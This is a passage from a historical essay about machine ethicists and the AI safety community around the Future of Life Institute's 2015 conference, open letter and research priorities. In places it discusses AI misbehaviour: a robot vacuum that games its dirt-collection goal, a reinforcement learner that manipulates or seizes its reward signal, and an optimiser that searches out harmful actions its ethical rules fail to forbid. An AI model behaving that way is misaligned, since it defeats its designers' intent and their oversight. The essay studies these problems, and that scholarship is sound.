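Some of these placements are debatable. Robin Hanson, for example, was both an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. But the three ethicists were Wendell Wallach, James Moor and Heather Roff, and their group would be small under any reasonable classification.

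Only Wallach's biography, out of 77, contains the phrase "machine ethics", and three contain "Friendly AI". Moor's covers his work on computer ethics, the Turing test and the philosophy of AI, but not his four kinds of ethical agent, so other participants could not have learned from it that he worked on machine ethics.

The booklet does not list everyone who attended. The caption to the group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names seven people who have no biography in the booklet, among them the writer Sam Harris and Tesla's co-founder JB Straubel. None of the seven was known for work in machine ethics. The Future of Humanity Institute, several of whose researchers attended, described the participants as AI researchers, AI safety researchers, lawyers, economists "and many others", without naming the machine ethicists who were there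 as a separate group.

### Wallach's count of two

In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Wallach recalled that he and Moor were the only people at the Puerto Rico conference who had been actively involved in the machine ethics community. At least five other participants worked on similar enough topics that his recollection is worth checking.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, studied how people make moral judgements. Shulman and colleagues had argued in 2009 that machine ethics could not fully succeed without this kind of research. But Greene's biography does not mention machines, so he counts as someone whose results machine ethicists could use rather than as a machine ethicist himself.

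Roff, then a visiting professor at the University of Denver, worked on the ethics of war. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*, FLI had invited her to present on autonomous weapons. The Andersons' definition of machine ethics excludes the question of whether an army may use such weapons, because that question is about how people should behave.

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, had worked across AI, psychology and philosophy. Her one-sentence biography does not mention ethics, and her link to the conference's subject was that she advised CSER.

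Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova, is a closer case. She worked on preferences, constraints and computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A machine that has to respect several people's wishes could use such methods. Rossi also co-chaired an AAAI committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues. But the research described in her biography in January 2015 was about preferences in general, not moral ones. By the end of that month she had joined FLI's scientific advisory board (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*).

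Bill Hibbard is the hardest of the five to exclude. He had written a book called *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* and debated with Luke Muehlhauser whether machines could learn what humans value. By subject matter alone, he was doing machine ethics, but so were Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, whose biography lists value learning among his topics. Richard Mallah of FLI might qualify too, since he listed "ethical ensembles" and "computational respect" as research interests.

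Wallach was counting members of a community, the people who had attended the same symposia and written for the same collections since 2005. By that measure, his count of two is accurate. A count by subject matter would be higher, and most of the additional people would come from AI safety.

### Backbenchers

Wallach also said that he and Moor, as "the ethicists in the room", were "backbenchers". The published programme supports his account of their own roles. It lists 17 speakers and 12 other panellists, and neither Wallach nor Moor is among them, although the lists of panellists may be incomplete. Neither man sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee.

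Other people who worked on ethics did speak. The last morning had a three-hour session on law and ethics, with talks by Greene, Roff and David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University. Most of the questions advertised for the session were legal, such as who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. Others were how to ensure that autonomous systems do what people want and, simply, "AI ethics?"

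The organisers put the question closest to machine ethics, how to give machines good goals, in a different session. On the Sunday morning, participants discussed how and when people might create human-level AI, and the organisers asked them to save questions about ethics and machines' goals for the afternoon. The afternoon session was on the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement of AI that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and its questions included whether friendly AI was possible and feasible. The speakers were Bostrom, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. So the conference did discuss how to give machines good goals, but the people on the platform were AI safety researchers, a computer scientist and technology founders.

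### What each side knew of the other

Wallach also said in the interview that he and Moor first encountered the concept of value alignment in Puerto Rico. He said that the people who talked about the concept "from the AI perspective" mostly had little or no idea that machine ethics existed.

The first claim is probably true of the phrase, which had only begun to spread in AI research the year before. The idea was not new to either man, since Wallach had written about Friendly AI and Moor had co-edited the book that contained Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. Hearing it from leading computer scientists may have been new. *Silo-Busting* (Wallach, 2017), the slides for Wallach's talk at FLI's 2017 Asilomar conference, put Stuart Russell's name beneath the words "Value Alignment". Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had spoken on the opening morning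 in Puerto Rico about the long-term future of intelligence. Nick Hay, one of his doctoral students, wrote in the booklet that he was interested in designing systems that "robustly learn to share our values".

Wallach's second claim does not fit every attendee. Muehlhauser had cited machine ethicists in print, and Allen had published a reply to Yudkowsky. Bostrom had helped to start the Yale working group on technology and ethics that Wallach later chaired, as Wallach said in the same interview. The priorities document, which Russell co-wrote, covered machine ethics by name. The claim is more believable for the AI researchers, who made up the largest group, and "by and large" allows for exceptions.

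The claim has some earlier support, though this also comes from Wallach. In the abstract of *Robot Morals and Human Ethics*, a 2016 talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, he wrote that scholars in AI and in neighbouring fields such as machine ethics worked in silos and "seldom know much about work progressing in complementary fields". In this version, the ignorance is on both sides. The talk also presented a project for bringing the fields together, which would matter more the wider the gap was.

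### The text of the letter

The letter begins with the state of AI research. The signatories write that for about twenty years the field had concentrated on intelligent agents, systems that perceive and act in some environment. "Intelligence" had come to mean roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Shared theory, more data and more computing power had brought successes in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and self-driving vehicles. Once such abilities become commercially valuable, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more investment in research.

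The signatories conclude from this that AI's effect on society is likely to grow. They consider the possible benefits huge and do not rule out an end to disease and poverty, so they argue that researchers should work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. They chiefly recommend more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They refer readers to the priorities document for examples of such research.

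The letter names neither machine ethics nor AI safety, and the words "ethics", "moral", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in it. It comes closest to machine ethics in a sentence on the disciplines involved, which range from "economics, law and philosophy" to computer security, formal methods and the branches of AI. Its nearest reference to AI safety is a mention of AAAI's 2008–09 Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. The signatories present that panel and other projects on AI's impacts as a significant expansion of a field that had "focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose". The letter does not mention AAAI's 2005 symposium on machine ethics, an earlier exception to that neutrality.

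The clause about doing "what we want" also fits AI safety better than machine ethics. It is close to the usual aim of AI safety, but in machine ethics the right action can go against what the user wants. The Andersons' reminder robot, for example, sometimes e-mails a physician against the patient's wishes. A machine ethicist could accept the clause by taking "we" to mean society, or the robot's designers, but the letter does not define "we".

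### Who signed

AI Magazine, which AAAI publishes, printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with the names of the first 112 signatories. Moor and Wallach are listed last, but little can be inferred from this. The magazine's editor said the names were in order of signing, but someone had probably sorted them, because leading AI researchers come first and the staff of MIRI are grouped together, followed by those of the Future of Humanity Institute. Greene, Roff, Boden, Rossi and Hibbard also signed.

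Eight other people prominent in machine ethics or robot ethics are missing from the 112:

- Colin Allen
- Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson
- Selmer Bringsjord, who works on formal logic as a way to control robots' behaviour
- Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who had proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots
- Matthias Scheutz, who studies moral reasoning in robots that work with people
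- Peter Asaro, a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons
- Alan Winfield, a roboticist who builds experimental ethical robots

Their absence is not evidence that they disagreed, because the early list mostly reflects who had been in Puerto Rico, and none of the eight had. Of the 77 people with biographies in the booklet, 65 are among the 112 names. Any of the eight may have signed later, when thousands of others did. Arkin was in contact with the same circle that month. AAAI had scheduled him to debate autonomous weapons on 29 January, with its president Thomas Dietterich, one of the letter's first signatories, as moderator.

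### What a signature shows

Signatories agreed that research on robust and beneficial AI is important and timely, and that useful work could start at once. Few people would object to either claim. Sandberg (2015), who had signed the letter himself, asked in *Artificial intelligence* who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial. He answered that AI research had traditionally concentrated on other things. Much of the press nevertheless presented the letter as a warning. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) objected to this coverage and called the text, even at its most ominous, "not ominous at all".

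Organisations with different concerns could each find those concerns reflected in the open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the announcement by the Cambridge centre CSER, described the signatories as AI scientists and AI safety researchers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter because the priorities attached to it included autonomous weapons.

Roman Yampolskiy's signature is the clearest evidence of how little agreement the letter required. Two years earlier he had published a paper that called machine ethics the wrong approach, yet he signed alongside the machine ethicists Moor and Wallach. All three could sign because the letter did not require them to agree on whether anyone should build moral machines. Moor's and Wallach's signatures therefore show that they were willing to appear under the label "robust and beneficial AI", but not that either man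 had come to share Bostrom's worries about superintelligence or planned to change his research.

The size of the list adds little on this point, because anyone could sign. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016), FLI verified e-mail addresses, filtered out spam and duplicates, and had a member of its team review the entries. Those checks can catch invented signatories, but they do not test anyone's knowledge of AI or ethics. The total grew quickly at first:

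| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | Over 70 | CSER |
| 18 January 2015 | More than 4,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| Winter 2015 issue, at press time | Nearly 7,000 | AI Magazine |
| 2026 | 11,251 | FLI's page for the letter |

That page, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), also gives an older, undated figure of "over 8,000" in its text. Its selection of prominent signatories includes neither Moor nor Wallach. It gives the publication date as 28 October 2015, which is wrong for the letter. FLI's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), is dated 11 January, as is CSER's. FLI's page for the January conference is dated 12 October 2015, so the October dates probably record when FLI posted the current versions of these pages.

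## What the research priorities document did with machine ethics

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the document attached to the open letter, mentions machine ethics by name in three places. Its drafters were Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey (then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute) and Max Tegmark (an MIT physicist and FLI's president). The version of 23 January 2015 has about eight pages of text and 95 references. It is dated twelve days after the letter, so the first signatories may have read a slightly different text.

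Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided the research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term part covers AI's effects on the economy, law and ethics, and computer science research for robust AI. They split the last of these into four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its requirements does nothing unwanted ("Did I build the right system?").
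- Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping meaningful human control over the system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?").

The long-term part applies the same four problems to systems that learn as broadly as people do and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. The document argues that this research is worthwhile even if such systems are unlikely, just as a small chance of fire justifies spending a modest amount on home insurance. It suggests that few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible, and notes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Machine ethicists who thought such systems far-fetched could still work on the short-term part.

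### A question about self-driving cars

Machine ethics first appears in the short-term part, as one of five topics under law and ethics, alongside privacy, professional ethics, autonomous weapons and liability for autonomous vehicles. The whole entry is three questions. How should an autonomous vehicle weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost? How should lawyers, ethicists and policymakers involve the public? Should there be national standards for such trade-offs?

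In a hypothetical example of the first question, a car can avoid an obstacle either by hitting a parked van, which will certainly do $20,000 of damage, or by swerving the other way, which has a one in a thousand chance of injuring a pedestrian. If the car minimises expected cost, it will risk the pedestrian whenever its programmers have valued an injury at less than $20 million, because 0.001 × $20 million = $20,000. Somebody has to choose that value, and it is reasonable to ask whether each manufacturer should choose its own.

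By the Andersons' definition, only the first question belongs to machine ethics, because the other two are about how people should regulate machines. Even the first is about what a car should do, and leaves out how a car could represent moral considerations or reason with them. If a government sets the value of an injury and a manufacturer programs it in, the car has only what Wallach and Allen called operational morality, since people have done all the moral thinking beforehand. Most machine ethicists wanted to go beyond operational morality.

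The entry is also the only one of the five without a reference. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark knew of works they could have cited, since they mention Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* two pages later, in the section on validity.

### Ethics as part of the specification

Verification produces theorems of the standard form "if the environment meets assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour meets requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still behave badly, and the research priorities document illustrates this with an example from the AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its container. So it repeatedly cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again.

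If the floor has 50 grams of dirt on it, a robot that cleans it once and stops collects 50 grams. A robot that goes through the cycle twenty times collects 1,000 grams and may leave the floor as dirty as at the start. A proof that this second robot collects as much dirt as possible would be correct. The mistake is in ψ, which should have been about how clean the floor is.

False assumptions can also cause problems. If the proof assumes a dry floor and someone has spilled milk, the robot may fail to meet its requirements. It may also meet its requirements but do damage because the assumption φ is false. For example, a robot required to clear away small objects, on the assumption that they are all rubbish, will also clear away an earring.

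Better proofs do not solve this problem, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" and so nobody can prove that a system which satisfies ψ will be either. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark add that software engineers often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code. The Andersons' medication robot has the same weakness. Even if it followed its published rule perfectly, it would report the religious patient whom it ought to leave alone.

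To write ψ, designers have to decide what good behaviour is in each area of use. The document calls this an ethical question that depends on which engineering techniques are available and how reliable they are. As an example, it cites Wallach and Allen's argument that the amount of computation an ethical theory requires matters. If a machine cannot apply a theory fast enough in an emergency, it needs an approximation that requires less computation.

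Applying a full ethical theory can take a great deal of computation. A car that judged manoeuvres by all their consequences, with ten options at each of six moments, would have to compare a million sequences, even without considering how other drivers might react. A rule such as "brake hard and stay in lane" requires no comparison, but someone has to find out how often it gives a worse result than the full theory and whether the difference is acceptable. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark therefore expected that designing simplified rules would require both ethicists and computer scientists. This is the document's strongest argument for collaboration, because it makes ethics part of the specification, and engineers cannot work without a specification.

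### Three techniques for ethical reasoning

The document also suggested that computational models of ethical reasoning might show which methods are reliable and computationally practical. It named three techniques for further research but did not explain them. A care robot whose patient refuses a drug can illustrate all three.

- Case-based reasoning settles a new case by finding similar old ones and adapting their outcomes. A semantic network, which is a web of concepts joined by labelled links, gives the program a way to compare cases. The robot's store might include a patient who refused a drug because of a false rumour. If the new patient also has a false belief about the drug, the robot proposes the old answer, unless it finds a difference that matters, such as a much greater risk of harm.
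- Hierarchical constraint satisfaction puts conditions in order of importance and looks for an action that meets them all. If there is none, the program gives up the least important condition first. Suppose the order is to prevent serious harm, respect refusals and keep to the schedule. The robot would then delay a dose sooner than override a refusal, and it would override a refusal only to prevent serious harm.
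- Weighted prospective abduction works backwards from a goal. Abduction is reasoning from a result to the hypotheses that would explain it or bring it about. The program supposes each possible action in turn, works out the consequences and discards any action that breaks a rule. It then uses weights to rank the rest. To get the patient well, the robot might consider persuasion, a call to the doctor, or hiding the drug in food. It would discard the last because it is deceptive, and compare the other two by how likely they are to work and how much good they would do.

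For case-based reasoning, the research priorities document cites a paper by Bruce McLaren from the 2006 special issue of IEEE Intelligent Systems. It does not mention inductive logic programming, the technique behind the Andersons' system.

### The contrast with value learning

Machine ethics appears in the long-term part only as an approach that may stop working. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark find it plausible that people will eventually want agents that act "autonomously and powerfully across many domains". They write that explicitly specifying human preferences for such agents "in the style of near-future machine ethics may not be practical", making it difficult to align the values of powerful systems with people's own.

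The research priorities document uses law as its example. Nobody knows how to write a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal version is far beyond current ability and would work badly in practice, because legislators expect people to interpret laws flexibly, case by case.

The research priorities document also identifies a problem with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This method lets designers reward good behaviour without defining it, but a very capable system might manipulate the reward signal or seize control of it. The document compares this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

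The drafters therefore recommend research on systems that acquire values while they run. One candidate is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from people's behaviour. Other candidates would use different models of how people think, or copy the way humans acquire ethical values. The drafters also point to Bostrom's review of indirect ways to specify goals. Their argument resembles Muehlhauser and Helm's but is much milder. Muehlhauser and Helm had predicted disaster, while the drafters predict only that explicit specification may be impractical.

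The passage describes machine ethics too narrowly. The field also had a bottom-up branch, which included Guarini's neural networks and Rzepka and Araki's web mining, and even the Andersons' program learned its rule from examples. *Moral Machines*, which the document cites, has a category for such work, and copying the way humans acquire values would fit easily into it.

The short-term part also contains a counterexample, case-based reasoning, which carries judgements over from past cases and so does not require anyone to specify all their preferences in advance. It suits the example of the law too, since the document's objection is that people apply laws case by case.

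The passage can be read more charitably. "Near-future machine ethics" may refer only to rules for limited uses, such as self-driving cars, not to the field's work on learning. Much of the practice of the time also fits the description. The Andersons wanted machines to have explicit principles, and although MedEthEx learned how to rank its duties, people had chosen the duties and an expert had to score every action. Repeating that work across many domains would be as impractical as writing the rules by hand.

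The training data also differ. MedEthEx and Guarini's networks learn from cases people labelled with the right answer, whereas inverse reinforcement learning learns from what people do. Behaviour provides far more data, but it is a less direct guide to what people value, let alone to what is right. For example, a robot that watched a forgetful patient miss half of the doses might infer that the patient didn't want them.

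The document's own account of validity explains this failure. It describes inverse reinforcement learning as assuming that the person being observed is a reinforcement learner, which is one of the assumptions labelled φ. If that assumption is false, the system can do exactly what its designers asked and still behave badly. So a value learner also needs an explicit specification of how people's choices relate to their values. This may be easier to write than a list of the values themselves, but the document does not argue that it is.

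Value learning also leaves open whose values a system should learn. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write of "our own values and preferences" and, like the signatories of the open letter, do not explain who "we" are. A machine ethicist might add that people's preferences include prejudices, and that a machine could learn those preferences accurately without learning anything about ethics. The passage gives good reasons to study how machines could learn values, but none of them justifies looking for the methods outside machine ethics.

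### Who contributed and whom the drafters cited

The first footnote credits János Kramár and Richard Mallah, who both contributed to FLI's work, with "major input". It also acknowledges feedback from 17 named people and "many others". Neither Wallach nor Moor is named. Of the people listed, Bill Hibbard, Luke Muehlhauser, Heather Roff and Francesca Rossi were the closest to machine ethics, and all four had been in Puerto Rico. Muehlhauser had cited the field at length in 2012, so at least one contributor knew its literature.

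Wallach or Moor may still have commented on the draft. According to the later version in AI Magazine, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the text with input from people at the conference, but its acknowledgements name neither Wallach nor Moor. The letter came from a similar group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) credits it especially to FLI's founders and Russell, in collaboration with other AI researchers.

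The table below sorts the 95 references by subject and counts each once.

| Subject | References |
|---|---|
| AI safety and the long-term future of AI | 22 |
| Other AI research, machine learning and decision theory | 21 |
| Verification, security and human control of machines | 20 |
| Economics and employment | 12 |
| Law, policy and autonomous weapons | 12 |
| Machine ethics and robot ethics | 6 |
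| Newspaper reports | 2 |

The six works on machine and robot ethics are *Moral Machines*, McLaren's paper, a paper on prospective logic by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, two general discussions of robot ethics by Peter Asaro and John Sullins, and a 2014 paper on an ethical robot by Alan Winfield and two colleagues. The drafters cite Winfield's paper only as work on verifying robots. Some other works could arguably join the six:

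- Asaro's paper on robots and just war
- the Principles of Robotics that a British research council published
- Alan Mackworth's paper on constraints
- a 1994 article on the "first law of robotics"

With all four included, machine ethics would still have fewer than half as many references as AI safety.

At least eight of the 22 references on AI safety have authors from MIRI, and six of those are MIRI technical reports. The list includes nothing by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson, Moor, Arkin or Bringsjord.

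The document also separates the two literatures, citing all six works on machine and robot ethics in the short-term part and all the MIRI works in the long-term part. This is partly because MIRI's staff had just written reports on several of the long-term problems, such as how a system that rewrites itself could trust its successor, while machine ethicists had published very little on machines of that kind. But machine ethicists' work on learning moral judgements was relevant to the long-term section on validity, which does not cite it.

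### What changed in the published versions

The version that AI Magazine published at the end of 2015 keeps the three questions about self-driving cars and the sentence about near-future machine ethics. The paragraph on ethics and validity is shorter because it omits the three techniques and the works cited for them. The text still cites Wallach and Allen, but their book is missing from the reference list. This was probably an oversight, since a 1995 article by Kristian Hammond and colleagues is also cited but not listed.

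The cuts were part of a general trim that also removed a passage on numerical methods, but they fell heavily on ethics. The February 2016 preprint, which has the same cuts, lists ten fewer references than the January 2015 version, and four of the missing works came from the paragraph on ethics. References to machine and robot ethics fell from six to three, while all the MIRI references remained.

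Two revisions affect the argument for value learning. The document now explains that people can interpret law flexibly because they presumably "already embody the background value systems that artificial agents may lack". This strengthens the argument, because it implies that a machine would need values before it could use a code of law properly. The account of inverse reinforcement learning now describes the person whom the system observes as a "rational or nearly rational actor" instead of a reinforcement learner. The new description is broader, but the forgetful patient may not fit it either.

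The drafters kept the first sentence of the conclusion and rewrote the rest. In the new text, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark object that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", and write that AI researchers have a duty to make sure AI's impact is beneficial. They were evidently more worried about how AI researchers would receive the agenda than how ethicists would.

### FLI's longer survey

FLI also produced a longer text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, with 34 pages and 137 references. It repeats most of the priorities document word for word and adds material on ethics, containment, forecasting and policy. The Future of Life Institute (2016) dates it 25 January 2016, but it is probably about a year older, because it addresses "potential grantees", lists a website visited in January 2015 and describes a book due that year as forthcoming.

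The survey contains much more about machine ethics. It cites Moor's 2006 paper on the nature, importance and difficulty of the subject three times (reference 73), and it lists Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter under the title "The singularity and machine ethics" (reference 78). The reference list also includes work by the Andersons and Bringsjord, but still nothing by Arkin.

Drawing on Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, the survey argues that any set of explicit moral rules is incomplete and will have perverse results outside the setting it was written for, and that moral philosophers disagree widely about which rules are right. It then suggests that this disagreement could be useful, because an "ensemble" of several moderately conflicting sets of rules might be more robust than any one of them. This idea may have come from Mallah, who contributed to the survey and had listed "ethical ensembles"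 among his interests in the conference booklet.

Suppose an ensemble contains three sets of rules, each of which wrongly approves one harmful action in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. If a machine acts only when all three approve, just one harmful action in a thousand gets through. But if each set also wrongly forbids one good action in ten, the machine will refuse about 27 per cent of good actions (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). The protection also depends on the mistakes being independent. All three sets may fail to cover an option that nobody had imagined, and a powerful optimiser might search for the harmful actions that all three allow.

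The survey has a separate section on ethics in its long-term part. Its first question is whether ethics should be a constraint on an agent's actions, one of its subgoals or its main goal. A delivery robot can illustrate the choice:

- With ethics as a constraint, the robot takes the fastest route that does not endanger anyone. The danger to people rules routes out but never makes one route better than another.
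- With ethics as a subgoal, safety and speed both earn points, so a sufficiently large gain in speed can outweigh a small risk.
- With ethics as the main goal, the robot makes deliveries only because, and only as long as, they do people good.

The survey describes treating ethics as a constraint as suitable for self-driving cars, but says it may not be robust enough for a more powerful system. It also reports an argument that making ethics the main goal would expose people's ethical models to more feedback, and so improve them in the long run. It does not discuss the possibility that, with a very powerful system, this feedback could come as serious harm. Shulman and colleagues worried about such harm from machines whose designers get the goals wrong.

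They trace the disagreement to a philosophical one about whether ethical values such as fairness and mercy differ in kind from other things people value, such as knowledge, fun and chocolate. If ethical values do differ, it makes sense to give them a separate place in the design. Otherwise, a machine that has learned what people value in general will also have learned ethics.

The next question is whether designers should formulate ethics directly or have the machine learn it from people's behaviour, writings or brains. The document cites all three of Wallach and Allen's approaches in *Moral Machines*: direct formulation (pages 83–86), learning (108–111) and hybrids (117–124). According to the document, direct formulation is enough for self-driving cars but hard to make precise enough for a superintelligence acting freely. If the machine learns ethics instead, people may be unable to inspect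 what it has learned, and it may misread the context or overfit, picking up accidental features of its examples.

The compilers also describe the field, which they call "Computational Ethics (a.k.a. Machine Ethics)". They list among its technical questions how to build systems that learn ethical content from humans, and how to estimate the damage from errors in what those systems learn. So they count value learning as part of machine ethics, although they kept the sentence contrasting the two in the previous section. Different people may have written the two passages. Either way, FLI had no settled view of whether value learning belonged to machine ethics or replaced it.

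The research priorities document also raises the questions of which values a system should preserve when people around the world disagree, who should decide, and when. As an example of existing work, it cites a 2011 chapter by the Andersons on learning how to rank conflicting ethical rules. The chapter's title indicates that the Andersons also wanted a machine to learn the duties, through a dialogue with ethicists, which would remove some of the hand-written specification in MedEthEx.

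This fuller treatment does not appear to have come from machine ethicists, since the survey's acknowledgements name none. The survey thanks MIRI for its technical agenda, Muehlhauser for a list of projects, Bostrom for *Superintelligence*, and about thirty other people, including Yudkowsky, for feedback. The balance of the references hardly changed. Ten of the 137, or 7 per cent, are on machine or robot ethics, compared with 6 per cent in the priorities document, and about twenty have authors from MIRI. One of the ten is the collection *Robot Ethics*, which contains Allen and Wallach's offer of collaboration. The survey cites it only for a remark that carmakers who halved road deaths might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

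The most promising common problem in the survey is how to test a machine's ethics before anyone builds a superintelligence. The survey suggests two methods. People could inspect the ethical content by hand, or they could test the system in various settings and have different ethical systems evaluate one another. The Andersons had done something similar on a small scale when they tested their rule on 14 cases. But a superintelligence would have more actions open to it than any system in a test, so its ethics would have to hold in situations that nobody could test in reality. The survey therefore favours elaborate simulated worlds, though it identifies two difficulties with them. Values such as courage and love are hard to simulate without losing most of their complexity, and if the simulated beings had moral standing, some of the tests would themselves be unethical.

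## Which machine ethicists took up long-term AI risk, 2015–2017

Few machine ethicists took up long-term risk after the open letter. Wendell Wallach often discussed superintelligence in these years, usually to say that other problems were more pressing. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University who had written on robot ethics, made the most detailed argument. Alan Winfield had rejected the worry in 2014, and Colin Allen had called himself sceptical in 2011. James Moor and the Andersons seem to have made no statement on long-term risk from 2015 to 2017, though Moor signed the letter.

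### Wallach's friendly scepticism

Wallach's book *A Dangerous Master*, published in June 2015, covers emerging technologies in general, from synthetic biology and geoengineering to AI. *Surviving the Techstorm*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes it as a book about how society predicts, weighs and manages the harms of new technology.

At the Carnegie Council launch of his book *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2015) predicted that disasters involving new technology would increase dramatically over the next twenty years. He said he hoped the prediction would prompt people to prove him wrong. He argued that people increasingly rely on complex systems they don't understand well, and that innovation is outpacing legal and ethical oversight.

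One of his examples was the "normal accident", Charles Perrow's term for a failure in which nobody has done anything wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, three components failed at the same time. The engineers had backups for each but had never considered that combination. They could not have considered every combination, because a plant with 1,000 components has about 166 million possible sets of three.

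Wallach worried about systems whose parts interact in ways nobody has foreseen, which could cause a catastrophe even if no machine had goals of its own. Bostrom, by contrast, worried about a system that pursues the wrong goal very capably. Wallach could therefore doubt that superintelligence was coming and still expect technology to cause disasters.

Wallach did doubt it, and in the talk he called himself "your friendly skeptic". He was friendly to engineers' optimism about the benefits of technology, but deeply sceptical that anyone knew enough about intelligence to build a machine equal to a human, let alone one far beyond. He gave one of his reasons in an interview by Shelton (2016), in *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines*. He thought that machines could take values into account in very limited settings, but that they would need consciousness and other capabilities nobody knew how to build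 to make explicit moral judgements in many different settings.

Wallach's view of moral judgement is a better reason to doubt that machines will be moral than to doubt that they will be dangerous, because the planning skill that worried Bostrom may not require consciousness. If Wallach was right, engineers might build a very capable planner long before they could give it good judgement, which would make Bostrom's problem worse.

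### Development in stages

Wallach disagreed with the safety researchers mainly about how machines would get from the abilities of 2016 to superintelligence. In a 2016 television interview, Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that people always discussed superintelligence as if it would arrive in one jump. He expected many stages, with "inflection point after inflection point" at which society could decide whether to continue. For example, researchers who tried to build a machine that feels pain would first have to ask whether their experiments were hurting it.

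Wallach also used inflection points to answer a well-known problem in technology policy. David Collingridge had observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control early, but that by the time people discover its harms, it is often too entrenched to change. In the launch talk, Wallach called this too simple, because opportunities to intervene keep appearing as a technology develops. His example was the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision that nobody could patent human genes, which he thought had changed the course of genomics.

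The argument works only if the stages last long enough for people to act. Suppose successive stages of AI development take four years, two years, one year, six months and so on, because each generation of machines speeds up work on the next. An oversight body that needs eighteen months to agree on a response could act only during the first two stages, and the whole sequence would be over in eight years. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton had raised this possibility in 2009. Wallach told Shelton that these windows "open and close very quickly", but he concluded that people should act soon on autonomous weapons and unemployment.

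Wallach thought superintelligence was very distant and possibly unachievable, but in the Carnegie Council interview he praised engineers who had already begun work on control and value alignment. They reasoned that by the time anyone knew whether superintelligence was achievable, it might be too late to find out how to manage it. Wallach accepted this reasoning and added that the same research would help with nearer problems.

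The worry about superintelligence also brought attention to those nearer problems. Wallach told Shelton that the few scholars who had called for responsible innovation in AI had been "in the wilderness" until the worry revived. He also found the attention frustrating, because newspapers kept printing pictures of the Terminator beside articles about AI. In *A dangerous master*, the abstract of a talk at the University of Waterloo, Wallach (2016) described the singularity as a "symbolic, yet speculative" picture of a total loss of human control, and called technological unemployment the more immediate worry. The day after his book launch, he was due to debate Bostrom in Ottawa about unemployment.

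### Wallach's turn towards governance

In the launch talk, Wallach mentioned machines with moral faculties as one suggestion among many. He spent more time on "governance coordinating committees", an idea he had developed with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. Each committee would monitor a whole technology, look for gaps in its oversight and coordinate the people who could fill them. It would prefer industry standards, professional codes and insurance policies to new laws, which are harder to revise when the technology changes. Wallach and Marchant suggested starting with AI and robotics, synthetic biology, or both.

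Wallach admitted that such "soft governance" is harder to enforce than law, and that it was unclear who would pay for the committees or give them authority. The enforcement problem matters most for long-term risk. If twenty laboratories could build a superintelligence and nineteen followed a voluntary code, the twentieth could still cause a disaster. A code that most companies follow would do a lot of good for the harms that Wallach thought more likely, such as accidents with self-driving cars.

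He wanted a firm prohibition on weapons that choose and kill their own targets. He doubted that an arms-control treaty would work, because the difference between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary one may be a few lines of code, which a country could add after the inspectors left. He proposed instead that the world treat a machine's decision to kill as an evil in itself, as it now treats slavery. In February 2016 he also recommended that 10 per cent of AI and robotics research funding go to studying and adapting to the effects of intelligent machines on society, as Shelton reported.

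The open letter is unlikely to have caused this turn. A book published in June 2015 was probably close to finished by January, and Wallach said he had suggested a presidential order against autonomous weapons before the campaign to ban them began. Afterwards he gained a larger audience and a grant from FLI. Most of his work on governance was not machine ethics by the Andersons' definition.

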